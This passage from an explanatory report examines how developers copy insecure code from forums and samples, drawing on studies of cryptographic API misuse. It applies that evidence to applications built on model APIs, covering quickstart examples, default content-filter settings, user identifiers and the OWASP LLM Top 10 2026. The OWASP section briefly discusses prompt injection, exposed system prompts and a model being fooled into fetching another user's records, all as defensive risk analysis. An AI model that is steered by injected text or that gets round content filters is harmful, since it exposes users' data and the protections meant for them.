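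Accepted answers were no safer than the full sample, with 45% insecure in both. Answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, were slightly safer, with 34% of 208 answers insecure.

Votes probably fail to filter out insecure answers because voters judge an answer by the results they can see. A programmer who pastes in the empty trust manager sees an error message disappear and has no sign that strangers can now read the app's traffic. Chen and colleagues found a group of 32 nearly identical insecure answers about encrypted connections. One included a warning, six others had warnings in the comments, and 25 had none. A user in the top 2% by reputation had posted nine snippets, apparently without realizing they were insecure.

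Warnings didn't seem to discourage copying. In their study of apps, Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings in the comments appeared in more apps than insecure snippets without them. The empty trust manager was one of the snippets with warnings. The warnings themselves are unlikely to have attracted developers. A popular snippet gets more copies and more comments, including critical ones.

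### What the developers said

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek (2019) surveyed developers of public GitHub projects containing code that closely matched Stack Overflow snippets with known cryptographic errors. They sent about 2,250 invitations, without mentioning security, and 133 developers completed the survey. Fifteen of them also gave interviews, in which the researchers revealed the flaw and asked how it had got into the code.

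Many developers trusted their own checking. Of 43 survey respondents who consult Stack Overflow about security, seven said they don't check the code they find there, and 36 described a method, most often reading the code until they understood it. But a person can understand what code does without recognizing that it is unsafe. More than half of the survey respondents had projects that used too few rounds of scrambling to turn a password into an encryption key. In the code, the round count is just a number, such as 20 where it should be at least 1,000.

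Four of the 15 interviewees blamed the flaw on their own lack of knowledge, and eight said that not knowing enough would hinder them whenever they worked with security code. Yet once the researchers had explained the flaw, 11 could describe a specific fix. They had been missing one fact about one function, which a comment in the original snippet could have supplied.

Security was often a low priority. Eight of the 12 interviewees who said they had used online forums for the project hadn't considered security when they took the code. One described his approach as "Just take, use, and go on." Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because most of the interviewees had not worked to a deadline, although more than half of the survey respondents had.

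Some interviewees wanted security to be someone else's job, much like the AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. Five said they would need a security reviewer to avoid similar mistakes, and two wanted to hand the work to an outside service. That is often sensible. Two others preferred to write their own security code, which is riskier than using an existing library because experts have usually tested the library.

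Seven interviewees thought the flaw didn't matter in their project. One, who had written a program for cheating in a game, may well have been right, because he used encryption only to generate an identifier for each subscriber and an attacker who broke it would gain little. Others argued that hardly anyone used their code. That is true of most small applications, but a flaw can still harm the few people who use them.

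None of the 15 developers had heard about the flaw before the interview. Afterwards, two fixed it, one deleted the project and one closed his GitHub account. The other 11 changed nothing, although most of them knew how to fix it.

Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who copy code safely, and such developers might have given the same answers. Participants may also have answered in ways that protected their pride. In the survey, 17 of the 104 people who described how they judge code from forums said they rarely or never use it directly, although the researchers had contacted everyone because their code matched code from a forum. The interviews are therefore better for identifying possible reasons than for measuring how common each one is.

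### Warnings beside the snippet

Developers who don't look for security advice might still use it if it appeared next to the code they were about to copy. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* by building a modified version of the website. When a neural network classified a snippet of encryption code as insecure, the page showed a warning, marked the faulty line and listed posts with safer code for the same purpose. If the developer copied the snippet anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder.

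Safer code was nearly always available. For 99.37% of the insecure examples, the researchers found a secure one on the site that served the same purpose. This standard is fairly loose, since the system recognized only eight kinds of cryptographic operation. When they also required the code to be very similar, the share dropped to about three quarters.

In the experiment, 27 participants, most of them students, had an hour to complete five encryption tasks in Java with the help of Stack Overflow. Sixteen used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one. The researchers again avoided mentioning security.

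The statistical model gave an effect of 1.303 on a logarithmic scale. To convert this into a ratio of odds:

e^1.303 ≈ 3.7

The odds of a secure solution were about 3.7 times as high on the modified site. If half of the solutions would have been secure without the warnings, this would raise the share to about 79%. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.4 to 9.4, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because five solutions by the same person aren't independent. The warnings didn't appear to make participants less likely to finish.

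The benefit varied by task. For creating an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure with the modified site, compared with 40% with the ordinary site. For making an app accept only one server's certificate, 77% were secure with the modified site and 33% with the ordinary one. For choosing an encryption method, most solutions were secure in both groups (87% and 82%).

The other two tasks went badly. In one, participants had to generate the random starting value that some kinds of encryption need, and only 46% of the solutions from the modified site were secure. Four of the insecure solutions reused code that the system had wrongly recommended. The rest combined pieces from separate posts that were each fine on their own but insecure together. In the other task, participants had to choose a safe version of the protocol for encrypted connections, and 38% of the solutions were secure. All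 the insecure ones came from snippets that the page had clearly marked as insecure.

The experiment tested the warnings, recommendations and reminder together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but participants' behavior gives some clues. Both groups copied insecure snippets at about the same rate relative to secure ones, so the warnings alone didn't stop people copying insecure code. The group with the modified site was more likely to discard an insecure snippet afterwards, which Fischer and colleagues credit to the reminder. Few participants used the list of safer posts, which received only 22 clicks in total. Participants usually found secure code by continuing their own search.

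A later remedy changes which search results developers see first. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) first had 192 developers search for help with encryption. They estimated at least a 22.8% chance that one of Google's top three results led to insecure code. They then moved pages with good examples up the results and pages with insecure ones down, and gave 218 developers programming tasks. Among those with the reordered results, people who used the search engine more submitted more secure and functional solutions. There was no such pattern in the group with Google's ordinary ranking. Only about a quarter of the people who started this second study finished it, so the sample may be unusually persistent. Still, the approach fits the earlier findings, since participants didn't need to notice a warning or even care about security.

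### Quickstart code for model APIs

A model provider has more control over its quickstart than anyone has over Stack Overflow. The provider writes the code, employs people who know the risks, and puts the example where new customers look first. Acar and colleagues recommended that official documentation include more secure code that developers can copy directly, based on problems real developers have run into, and a quickstart already has the right format for this.

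Developers who build on AI models probably copy code for much the same reasons. The programmer of the homework helper wants it to answer algebra questions and can see immediately whether it does. Judging by the Android results, this programmer is unlikely to search for safety advice and may not follow a link to it. A safeguard included in the first working example would reach them anyway. The figures for hash functions suggest that developers readily copy secure code when that is what they find.

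The typical mistake in an application built on an AI model, however, is to leave a safeguard out. Developers went looking for the empty trust manager because a security check had produced an error, and the empty trust manager switches that check off. A tutor built from a quickstart with no content filter runs without an error, so the programmer has no reason to look for anything more. Warnings beside the code would also be harder to design, since there is no faulty line to mark. A system could flag every example that lacks a filter, but that would include most short examples, and developers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

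Cryptographic code is also easier to judge without knowing the application. A fixed encryption key in the source code is a mistake in a banking app and in most games. Whether to have a teacher check a model's replies or to use the hints-only rule depends on who uses the application and for what, so neither question can be settled in a quickstart.

A few mistakes with model APIs are almost as clear-cut as the cryptographic ones. They include publishing a secret access key inside an app, running a model's reply as code without checking it, and letting the model decide whose records to fetch when the login already identifies the user. A classifier could plausibly recognize these patterns, and a provider can keep them out of its own examples. It is worth doing this from the start, because correcting an example later wouldn't fix the copies developers have already made.

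A developer can make even a good example insecure by adapting it. Suppose the provider's sample code for tools takes the user's identity from the login. The provider doesn't know how the homework helper handles logins, so the sample needs a placeholder there. A programmer in a hurry might fill it with the number the student typed into the chat, which would defeat the safeguard. Participants made a similar mistake when they combined sound encryption snippets into insecure code. Including a working sample login would make this mistake less likely, but it would make the example longer.

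Developers who can't get a long example working will look for a simpler one elsewhere. Providers are well placed to measure how often this happens. OpenAI, for example, could randomly show new customers either a minimal quickstart or one that includes its free content filter and a safety identifier. A month later, it could check its own records to see how many accounts in each group were using the two safeguards and how many had never sent a successful request.

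## Interface design and default settings

Safeguards in sample code reach only the developers who copy it. A provider can reach the others through the API's default settings, the options it offers, and its error messages. Most of the evidence on these design choices comes from cryptography libraries. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how programmers use these libraries, and they can usually tell from the code alone whether the result is secure.

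### How "AES" turns into weak encryption

AES is a widely trusted method of encryption. It works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a program that encrypts a longer text also needs a "mode", a rule for treating one block after another. Electronic codebook (ECB) is a weak mode that only experts have any reason to use, but a Java programmer can end up with it without having heard of it:

1. The programmer writes `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`. The text in quotation marks can name a method, a mode and a way of filling up the last block, as in "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding", but only the method is compulsory.
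2. The library fills in the missing parts and chooses ECB as the mode.
3. The program encrypts each block separately with the same key.
4. The data decrypts correctly and no error appears, so the programmer moves on.

If M₁, M₂ and so on are the blocks of the original text, K is the key and E is the encryption function, ECB computes each encrypted block like this:

Cᵢ = E(K, Mᵢ)

Identical blocks always give identical results. Someone who steals a file of passwords encrypted this way can see which ones match without decrypting any of them. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by combining each block with the previous encrypted block, starting from a random value C₀:

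Cᵢ = E(K, Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

The symbol ⊕ means combining two blocks bit by bit. Because the starting value is random, encrypting the same password twice gives two different results.

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* that Android's documentation didn't mention that ECB was the default encryption mode. A developer could learn this only by experimenting, searching the web or reading the library's source code.

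### Mistakes in 88% of apps

Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store in mid-2012, about a tenth of which used cryptography. They wrote a program that traces the values passed to each cryptographic function back to their origin and checks them against six rules. One rule forbids ECB, and another forbids writing a fixed encryption key into the app, where anyone can extract it. The program finished analyzing 11,748 apps and found at least one violation in 10,327 of them, or 88%.

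The most common mistake was using the ECB encryption mode, which appeared in 7,656 apps. In 2,000 of these, the developer had asked for ECB by name. In the other 5,656, nearly three quarters of the total, the developer had not specified a mode and got ECB by default.

Egele and colleagues recommended a safer default, and their figures also allow an estimate of how much it could have achieved. ECB was the only mistake in 3,033 apps. If a better default had fixed every one of these, including those whose developers chose ECB deliberately, 7,294 apps would still have had at least one mistake:

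7,294 / 11,748 ≈ 62%

The most common mistake came largely from a bad default, but changing it would have left most apps insecure in some other way. A default supplies only what the developer leaves out, so a better one would not have removed the fixed keys in the code of 3,644 apps.

Developers also override good defaults. Android's library generates a random starting value for CBC if the developer doesn't provide one, yet 1,932 apps provided a constant. One likely reason is that decryption needs the same starting value. A developer who doesn't know to store it alongside the data gets garbled text, and using a constant fixes this.

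The developer of one open-source password manager was conscientious but struggled for two years to choose secure encryption settings. The first versions used ECB, with two random bytes in front of each password to disguise repetition. ECB encrypts each block separately, so this protected only the first 14 bytes of the password. The developer then switched to CBC but wrote a fixed starting value into the app, so two copies of the same password still had a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the same encrypted text. Later versions used random starting values but took them from Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

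The 88% figure counts broken rules, not all of which are dangerous. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) object in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that such studies had not examined whether their findings were valid and how severe they were. One library that broke a rule in 2012, Google's own tool for checking app licenses, used encryption only to obscure its data. But Egele and colleagues easily decrypted the traffic of a game with at least 50 million installations, using a key they found in the app.

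Misuse remained common in later Java code. In *CryptoExplorer*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) report at least one mistake in 72% of 2,324 projects on GitHub, but their rules and tools differed from the earlier study's, so the drop from 88% isn't evidence of improvement. They also asked four people with computer science backgrounds to study examples of misuse. The participants often spotted a wrong value at a glance but had to read carefully to notice a missing call. A result from four people is barely evidence, but it fits the concern that developers building on AI models won't notice when a safeguard is missing.

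### Knowing what to do but not how

Default settings help people who don't choose a setting themselves. In *Jumping Through Hoops* (2016), Nadi, Krüger and colleagues studied what goes wrong when developers try to make the choices themselves. They analyzed 100 of the most-viewed Stack Overflow questions about Java cryptography and 100 GitHub projects, and surveyed 11 developers and then another 37.

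Of the 93 questions that were actually about cryptography, 53 came from people who knew roughly which method they needed but couldn't work out how to use the library. One called the right function to encrypt part of some data but ignored the encrypted result it returned. Another 14 lacked basic knowledge, such as one who wanted to "decrypt" a hash, which is impossible by design. These counts are approximate because the two researchers who sorted the questions agreed only moderately about the obstacles.

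In the larger survey, 65% of developers (24 people) found their usual cryptography library hard to use. Nine of the 24 rated themselves very knowledgeable about cryptography, so better education alone would probably not solve the problem. Developers mostly complained that the libraries offered too many low-level parts. One wrote, "Most developers need simple high-level abstractions." Another complained that ECB was a misleading default.

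Stack Overflow questions are a better record of difficult interfaces than of dangerous defaults. A developer who requests AES encryption and gets the insecure ECB mode by default sees no error that would prompt a question.

### Five Python libraries

By 2016, several groups had written simpler cryptography libraries with safer defaults, but nobody had tested whether they led to safer code. Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017). They assigned each of 256 Python developers to one of five libraries. Some participants worked with a single shared key, and others with public and private keys.

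The Android participants had received no hint about security. In this experiment, the instructions described an app for people who gather evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked. The experiment therefore tested whether developers who already cared about security could achieve it.

The table compares each library with PyCrypto, the most popular one, on the tasks that use a single shared key. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

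| Library | Designed to be easy to use | Odds of a working solution | Odds that a working solution was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2* |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7* | 19 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6* | 11 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |

All three simplified libraries made secure code much more likely, mostly by giving developers fewer ways to make mistakes. PyCrypto, for example, let participants choose the encryption method, and 11 chose DES, which is obsolete. PyCrypto's documentation advised against DES, but the first search results contained sample code that used it, and nine of the 11 named web pages with insecure snippets as their source. PyNaCl did not offer this choice, so its users could not make that mistake.

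Keyczar shows the limit of this approach. It had the highest odds of security, but participants produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure. The odds estimate of 25 has a plausible range of 6 to 95. One participant called the documentation "awful". As with the official Android documentation in the earlier experiment, few people finished, but those who finished did well.

The benefit also stopped where the simple part of a library ended. The designers of cryptography.io provide ready-made "recipes" for common tasks and a lower layer labeled "hazmat", for hazardous materials. Shared-key participants could use the recipes, but those working with public and private keys needed the lower layer. For them, the statistical model multiplies the library's advantage over PyCrypto by 0.08:

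19.34 × 0.08 ≈ 1.5

The advantage had nearly disappeared. Missing features also caused trouble. PyNaCl and Keyczar had no built-in way to check certificates, so participants had to improvise or give up. Across all five libraries, only 22% of participants got certificate checks to work, and none of those solutions was secure. Many participants using PyNaCl or PyCrypto also wrote their own, weaker methods of turning a password into a key. Participants using cryptography.io did this much better, probably because its documentation put a suitable function near the encryption example.

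Good examples mattered most for getting code to work, but they didn't make up for the effect of a complicated interface on security. In 78 of the 396 working solutions, about 20%, the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't. These developers wouldn't have searched for further advice, so any correction had to reach them without their looking for it.

### Warnings from the library

The library can deliver that correction, since it runs whenever the developer tests the program. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto to print a warning when a program used a weak method. The warning included a description of the problem and its risk, the line of code, a secure replacement, and a way to turn off future warnings. Developers saw it in the same window as the program's other output, without installing anything extra.

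In an online experiment, 53 Python developers used either the modified or the ordinary PyCrypto. The modified library printed a warning for 11 solutions, and the participants made eight of them secure (73%). In the other group, 22 solutions contained mistakes that would have triggered a warning, and only one of them ended up secure. The odds of a secure result were therefore 56 times as high with a warning:

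(8 / 3) / (1 / 21) = 56

With so few cases, the true ratio could be far smaller, although a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Overall, 51% of solutions were secure with the modified library and 27% with the ordinary one. A large majority of those who started with the modified library quit before finishing, compared with just over half in the other group. But only five of the people who quit had seen a warning, so the warnings can't explain most of the difference in quitting.

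The group with the modified library produced 22 insecure solutions at some point, and only 11 of them triggered a warning. The others contained mistakes that the researchers hadn't programmed the library to detect, such as a fixed starting value. People who followed the advice rarely copied the suggested code exactly. Most switched to AES but chose CBC, which was also secure, instead of the recommended mode.

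A follow-up study, *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020), asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what such messages should contain, because the original design had borrowed from warnings for ordinary computer users.

A model provider could add similar warnings to its API libraries. If the homework helper sends no user identifier, the library could print a note in the programmer's console. But Gorski and colleagues warned only about methods that are always weak, so their library had no false alarms. A developer could leave out the identifier by mistake, or because the program sorts old documents overnight and has no users. The warning would work better for a practice that is rarely justified, such as putting a secret access key into code that runs in the user's browser.

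### What a minimal request gets

The smallest useful request to a model API contains the name of a model and some text. The table shows what a developer gets by default with such a request. The entries for Anthropic and Microsoft describe their services as of 2025.

| Service | Runs automatically | Settings the developer can change | Left for the developer to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | The model's training and OpenAI's own checks for severe misuse | Moderation scores on request | Code that acts on the scores; a safety identifier for each user |
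| Google's Gemini API | The model's training and fixed filters for core harms, such as danger to children | Five filters, all off for Gemini 2.5 and later | A threshold for each filter; code that handles blocked replies |
| Anthropic API | The model's training and Anthropic's monitoring | No filter thresholds | A separate content filter, if the application needs one |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at a medium threshold | Thresholds, with Microsoft's approval needed to switch filters off entirely | Code that handles blocked replies |

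Microsoft and OpenAI sold access to many of the same models but set different defaults, so the choice of defaults can't depend only on the safety of the model itself. Microsoft sells mainly to organizations, which may prefer to start with a cautious setting and relax it later if they can justify doing so.

### Google switches its filters off

Google is the clearest case of a provider changing its default safety settings, and the change was evidently under way in November 2025. Google told developers then that the Gemini API blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe unless they changed the settings. Further down the same page, it gave the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some", the medium threshold, for the rest. A developer who read only the first statement would have been wrong about the newer stable models.

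By October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models in all five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safety filters. It cited "the model's inherent safety" as the reason. Developers can't disable some other protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover.

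A hypothetical calculation helps explain Google's reason. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows two hypothetical models that each write a million replies.

| | Older model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful replies blocked | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of blocked replies that were harmful | 48% | 0.9% |

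The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but with the safer model more than 99% of the replies it blocks are harmless. At some point a provider may reasonably decide that blocking 90 harmful replies does not justify annoying 9,999 users. Whether Gemini has reached that point depends on how often the unfiltered model produces harmful text and how often the filter is wrong, and Google gives neither figure with its explanation. Google does acknowledge that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. An average over all applications can also hide large differences, because an application that attracts people trying to provoke the model will see many more harmful replies than one that summarizes invoices.

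In 2025, Google told developers to adjust the filter settings only if their application consistently required it, which discouraged them from weakening the filters. Google gives nearly the same advice now, but the filters are off by default, so following it means leaving them off. The programmer of the homework helper, whose users are fourteen, might well take this advice as a reason not to turn them on.

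Developers can also lose a filter without changing any safety setting. If an application never set a threshold, its filter depends on the model's default. When the developer changes the model name from an early Gemini model to a current one, that default goes from medium to off. The code still runs, and most replies look the same.

Some of the documentation is also inconsistent. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its cloud service, lists "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward. Yet as of June 2026, the instructions for a sample request further down still labeled the medium threshold "(default)". A developer who consulted those instructions would believe the application had a filter.

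Even developers who want the filters can easily turn on too few of them. Google's main code sample sets a strict threshold for hate speech and leaves out the other four categories. Any category not set in a request keeps its default, so a programmer who pastes the sample into the homework helper gets a filter for hate speech but none for sexual content. The sample would be safer if it set every category and let developers delete the ones they don't need.

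### What the scores mean

A content filter usually assigns a score, then compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. For each category of harm, Google's cloud service estimates how likely the text is to belong to the category and how serious the harm would be, scoring each from 0 to 1. It sorts each score into one of four levels (negligible, low, medium or high). Under its usual method, the service blocks the text if either level reaches the developer's threshold.

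Google illustrates this with an example in which a model is told to be as mean as possible and asked for five disrespectful things the user might say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter gives the reply a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31 for harassment, both of which count as medium. The sample uses the strictest threshold, so the service blocks the reply, but the medium threshold would have blocked it too. Google defines harassment as comments that target another individual, yet this reply is aimed at the universe. Blocks like this would soon lead the developer of a comedy app to look for a way to turn the filter off.

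The standard Gemini API blocks content based only on the probability that it is unsafe, not on its severity. Google warns that "The robot slashed me up" may score lower than "The robot punched me", although many people would consider it worse. The two services use the same threshold names, so a developer who moves an application between them may get different results from the same setting.

The "Block none" setting still returns ratings with the reply, which the developer can log or use in custom rules, while "Off" returns no ratings. By making "Off" the default, Google also removed information that might have alerted a developer to a problem. Google's cloud service lets anyone choose "Off" but restricts "Block none" to certain customers.

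Developers who use OpenAI can get moderation scores in two ways. They can send any text to a free moderation service in a separate request, or ask for scores in the same request that generates the reply. The second option is easier to add to existing code and avoids an extra call. The scores don't block anything, so a homework helper, for example, would have to compare each score with a threshold and show the student something else if the score is too high. If a programmer requests the scores but never writes the comparison, the application appears to have a filter when someone skims the code.

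### Identifying users

OpenAI recommends that developers send a code for each user in the optional `safety_identifier` parameter, which doesn't examine content. OpenAI can use the code to trace abuse to one person, give the developer more specific feedback, and reduce the risk that one user's behavior disrupts service for everyone. It recommends making the code by hashing the username or email address, so that the developer doesn't send personal details. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session code instead.

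An application can run without errors and still send poorly chosen user identifiers. OpenAI's example contains the placeholder "user_123456". If the programmer of the homework helper leaves it there, every student's requests will appear to come from the same user, and if OpenAI blocks that user, the whole school will lose its tutor. If the application generates a new random code for every request, the identifiers won't connect one student's requests to each other. A plain hash of a school email address does little to hide the student's identity, because anyone with a class list could hash every address and compare the results. Adding a secret value known only to the application before hashing prevents this.

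Developers using OpenAI's APIs also have to supply the user's identifier separately for each API and session, because it does not carry over. The Realtime API, which handles live sessions such as voice conversations, takes it in a separate header. A voice mode added to an existing product will therefore have no identifier until the developer adds one there.

OpenAI could catch some of these mistakes automatically. An account that sends 50,000 requests a day under a single identifier has probably copied the example, so OpenAI could alert the developer with few false alarms. Requiring the parameter would be simpler, but developers could get around the requirement by entering any constant.

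### How strict a default should be

The best argument for strict defaults is that they reach developers who don't read the documentation. A safer default encryption mode, for example, would have reached the 5,656 Android apps that used ECB because it was the default. Similarly, if the programmer of a homework helper never opens a page about safety settings, Google's default determines whether the app runs on "off" or "medium".

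Strict defaults also leave the adjusting to the developers who are more likely to notice that they need it. A developer writing dialogue for a violent video game will notice blocked replies within minutes and can loosen the filter, whereas one who needs a stricter filter for children may notice nothing until a parent complains.

But changing the default from ECB to CBC takes nothing away from users, since CBC encrypts the same data for nearly the same effort, while a content filter makes an application worse whenever it blocks something legitimate. An application that helps lawyers summarize assault cases or students discuss a war novel would run into a violence filter constantly. In the Gemini API, a blocked reply also arrives as an error with no text. A developer who has never seen one may not have written code to handle it, in which case the user would see a blank screen or a crash.

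If a filter wrongly blocks enough requests, developers will turn it off, perhaps with a line of code copied from a forum, and they may disable every category to fix a problem with one. A strict default could therefore leave some applications with less protection than a moderate one. The constant starting values in Android apps suggest that people do override a safe setting when it causes trouble, but they are weak evidence of how many developers would disable a content filter. Providers can measure this directly because every API request either includes its settings or omits them.

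The provider doesn't know who will use an application. This is a bigger problem for harassment and sexual content than for the harms Google always blocks, because no single threshold for such content suits both a novelist and a fourteen-year-old.

These objections apply more to a strict default for every category than to having any default filter. A provider could block only content with a high probability of harm, which would produce fewer false alarms than the old medium threshold. Alternatively, it could make "Block none" the default, which would let every reply through but still send developers the ratings. This would use some computing power, and most developers would probably ignore the ratings, but those who checked their logs might notice problems early.

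### Asking instead of guessing

A provider can require developers to choose a setting instead of supplying a default. Egele and colleagues suggested banning calls that don't specify the encryption mode, so that a developer who wrote only "AES" would get an error and have to pick a mode. This makes developers aware of the choice, but they may still choose badly. In the Python experiment, developers who had to choose an encryption method often chose DES, a weak cipher.

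The same idea would work better if providers asked developers a question they can answer. Few programmers know whether their application needs a medium or a high threshold for harassment, but nearly all know whether children will use it. Google or OpenAI could ask this when a developer creates an access key and set the thresholds accordingly. The programmer of the homework helper would get stricter filters by ticking a box. Some developers would answer falsely or reuse a key for another project, and the provider would have to keep the filters for each audience up to date. The answer could also affect legal duties, which might tempt companies to give the answer that imposes fewer duties.

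An interface can prevent some mistakes by removing the choice that leads to them, as PyNaCl did with encryption methods. The homework helper is unsafe if the model supplies the student number for a score lookup. A provider's library could let developers mark such a value as coming from the login, then hide it from the model and insert it when the tool runs, so nothing a student writes could change it. This safeguard requires no judgment about the audience and doesn't block legitimate requests.

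The Python experiment suggests that safe defaults need two things to work. The library has to support the login systems developers use, or they will write their own workaround, as participants did when PyNaCl couldn't check certificates. The documentation also has to show the protected version in the first example of a tool.

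## Written guidance, training and reminders

Defaults and well-designed libraries suit decisions that are the same in nearly every application. A model provider can't preset the rule that an algebra tutor gives only hints, or choose who reads complaints. For decisions like these, somebody has to tell the developer what to do, and the developer has to do it. Researchers have studied guides, lists of risks, reminders, courses and advice from colleagues. Many of the studies measured what the material contained or what people said about it, and few followed developers beyond a single task.

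### Nineteen security guides

For *Developers Need Support, Too*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017) searched the web for general security advice, using variations of the words "developer", "security" and "guide". They left out question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow and ended up with 19 guides, from publishers including Google, Apple, Microsoft, the US Federal Trade Commission and the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The researchers recorded which topics and teaching aids each guide contained.

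| Topic or teaching aid | Guides that had it (out of 19) |
|---|---|
| Cryptography, secure connections, privileges, checking user input | At least 14 each |
| Testing | 10 |
| Logging | 7 |
| Collecting less personal data | 7 |
| Choosing trustworthy libraries | 6 |
| Code ready to copy | 5 |
| Laws and regulations | 2 |
| A step-by-step tutorial | 1 |
| Exercises | 0 |

Most of the guides were easy to search and offered advice at several levels of detail, but they rarely showed developers how to carry it out. Most of the ready-made code was for setting up an encrypted connection. In the Android experiment described earlier, some participants understood the secure approach but couldn't write code that ran, and most of these guides would not have helped them do so.

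The missing topics matter most to independent developers and small companies. A large company has lawyers to explain the rules on children's data, but Acar and colleagues point out that these smaller developers may have no compliance staff. The researchers suspect that the gaps exist because the guides are written mainly by technical security people, and they suggest adding legal experts and teachers to the teams.

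The guides' age was a smaller problem. Ten of the 15 guides with a known date were less than about two years old, although one Microsoft guide dated from 2003. Advice about AI models goes out of date faster. For example, a guide from early 2025 that told developers to rely on Gemini's default filters would have been wrong about the newer models by the end of that year.

The review covers guides that developers find when they search for security advice. Few participants in the Android experiment mentioned security in their searches, so most would never have seen these guides. Acar and colleagues also did not measure whether the guides change developers' code, and they knew of few if any general guides that anyone had tested that way.

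### A vote checked against incidents

The best-known guidance for applications built on large language models (LLMs) is OWASP's list of the ten most important risks. The third edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, 6,639 of the records had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by type of risk.

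The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that practitioners give a much-feared risk 90 points out of 100 and the incident records give it 10, while a neglected risk gets 20 from practitioners and 90 from the records:

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 37.5

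The feared risk ranks well above the neglected one when the vote counts for more than the data. With equal weights, the neglected risk would lead by 55 to 50. OWASP favors the vote because it reasons that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

The practitioner vote and the incident records disagreed most about two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation, where a model gives a false answer that someone or something then acts on, was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. The vote and the records agreed closely about leaks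 of sensitive information, in second place, and about excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to teams defending hard against it, so that fewer clean attacks reach a public database. That may be true of mature security teams, but it fits less well with the system prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, where most companies had only a weak visible defense against prompt injection or none. The explanation is also suspect because it lets either a low or a high count serve as evidence of a serious risk.

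The way incidents are recorded could explain part of the gap. A security advisory may describe a missing check in a program without mentioning that an attacker would exploit it through a prompt. More than half of the prompt injection cases that Shifat and colleagues found in advisories also involved excessive agency, so a method that gave each incident only one label would probably have counted fewer prompt injection cases.

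The result for misinformation is easier to believe, because Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' concern about unreliable models and the incident reports. The two findings may not be fully independent, though, because they may draw on some of the same incident records.

### Using the list

Several entries apply to the homework helper. Excessive agency covers a score lookup that can fetch any student's record. Unbounded consumption, in sixth place, covers a student whose script sends thousands of questions at the programmer's expense. Misinformation covers a wrong version of the quadratic formula. Hidden context exposure, in eighth place, covers the system prompt and other text that users aren't supposed to see. According to SC Media's summary of the advice, developers should assume that users can discover this text, keep passwords and access keys out of it, and never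 rely on it as the only control over who may do what.

All ten entries share one main recommendation, which is that developers should build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, and "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Wilson told ReversingLabs that in the project's early days, prompt injection seemed comparable to older attacks that careful programmers could largely avoid, but that the comparison had proved false. For example, the homework helper should take the student number from the login.

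Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, questions the emphasis on limits. He agrees in principle with containing damage but expects the industry to respond by adding ever more approval steps. He argues that an agent's behavior is new each time it runs, so nobody can inspect it in advance, and developers would do better to detect failures quickly and correct them. His argument is reasonable for an agent that repairs servers but weak for a score lookup, where a fixed rule prevents the failure completely without any disadvantage to the student.

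A lone programmer may find the list long, and OWASP now also publishes a separate top ten for agents. Invicti notes that neither list covers all the risks on its own. The 2026 edition links its entries to nine other security frameworks, which helps a company's compliance staff more than a programmer working alone.

### What a download count measures

The new edition "surpassed 10,000 downloads within its first 48 hours", according to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which presents this as a sign of continued demand. A download shows at most that someone has learned of the advice, the first of the four steps from a practice to a running application. Even if every download came from a different application developer, and half of them got through each of the three remaining steps, the list would change far fewer applications:

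10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1,250

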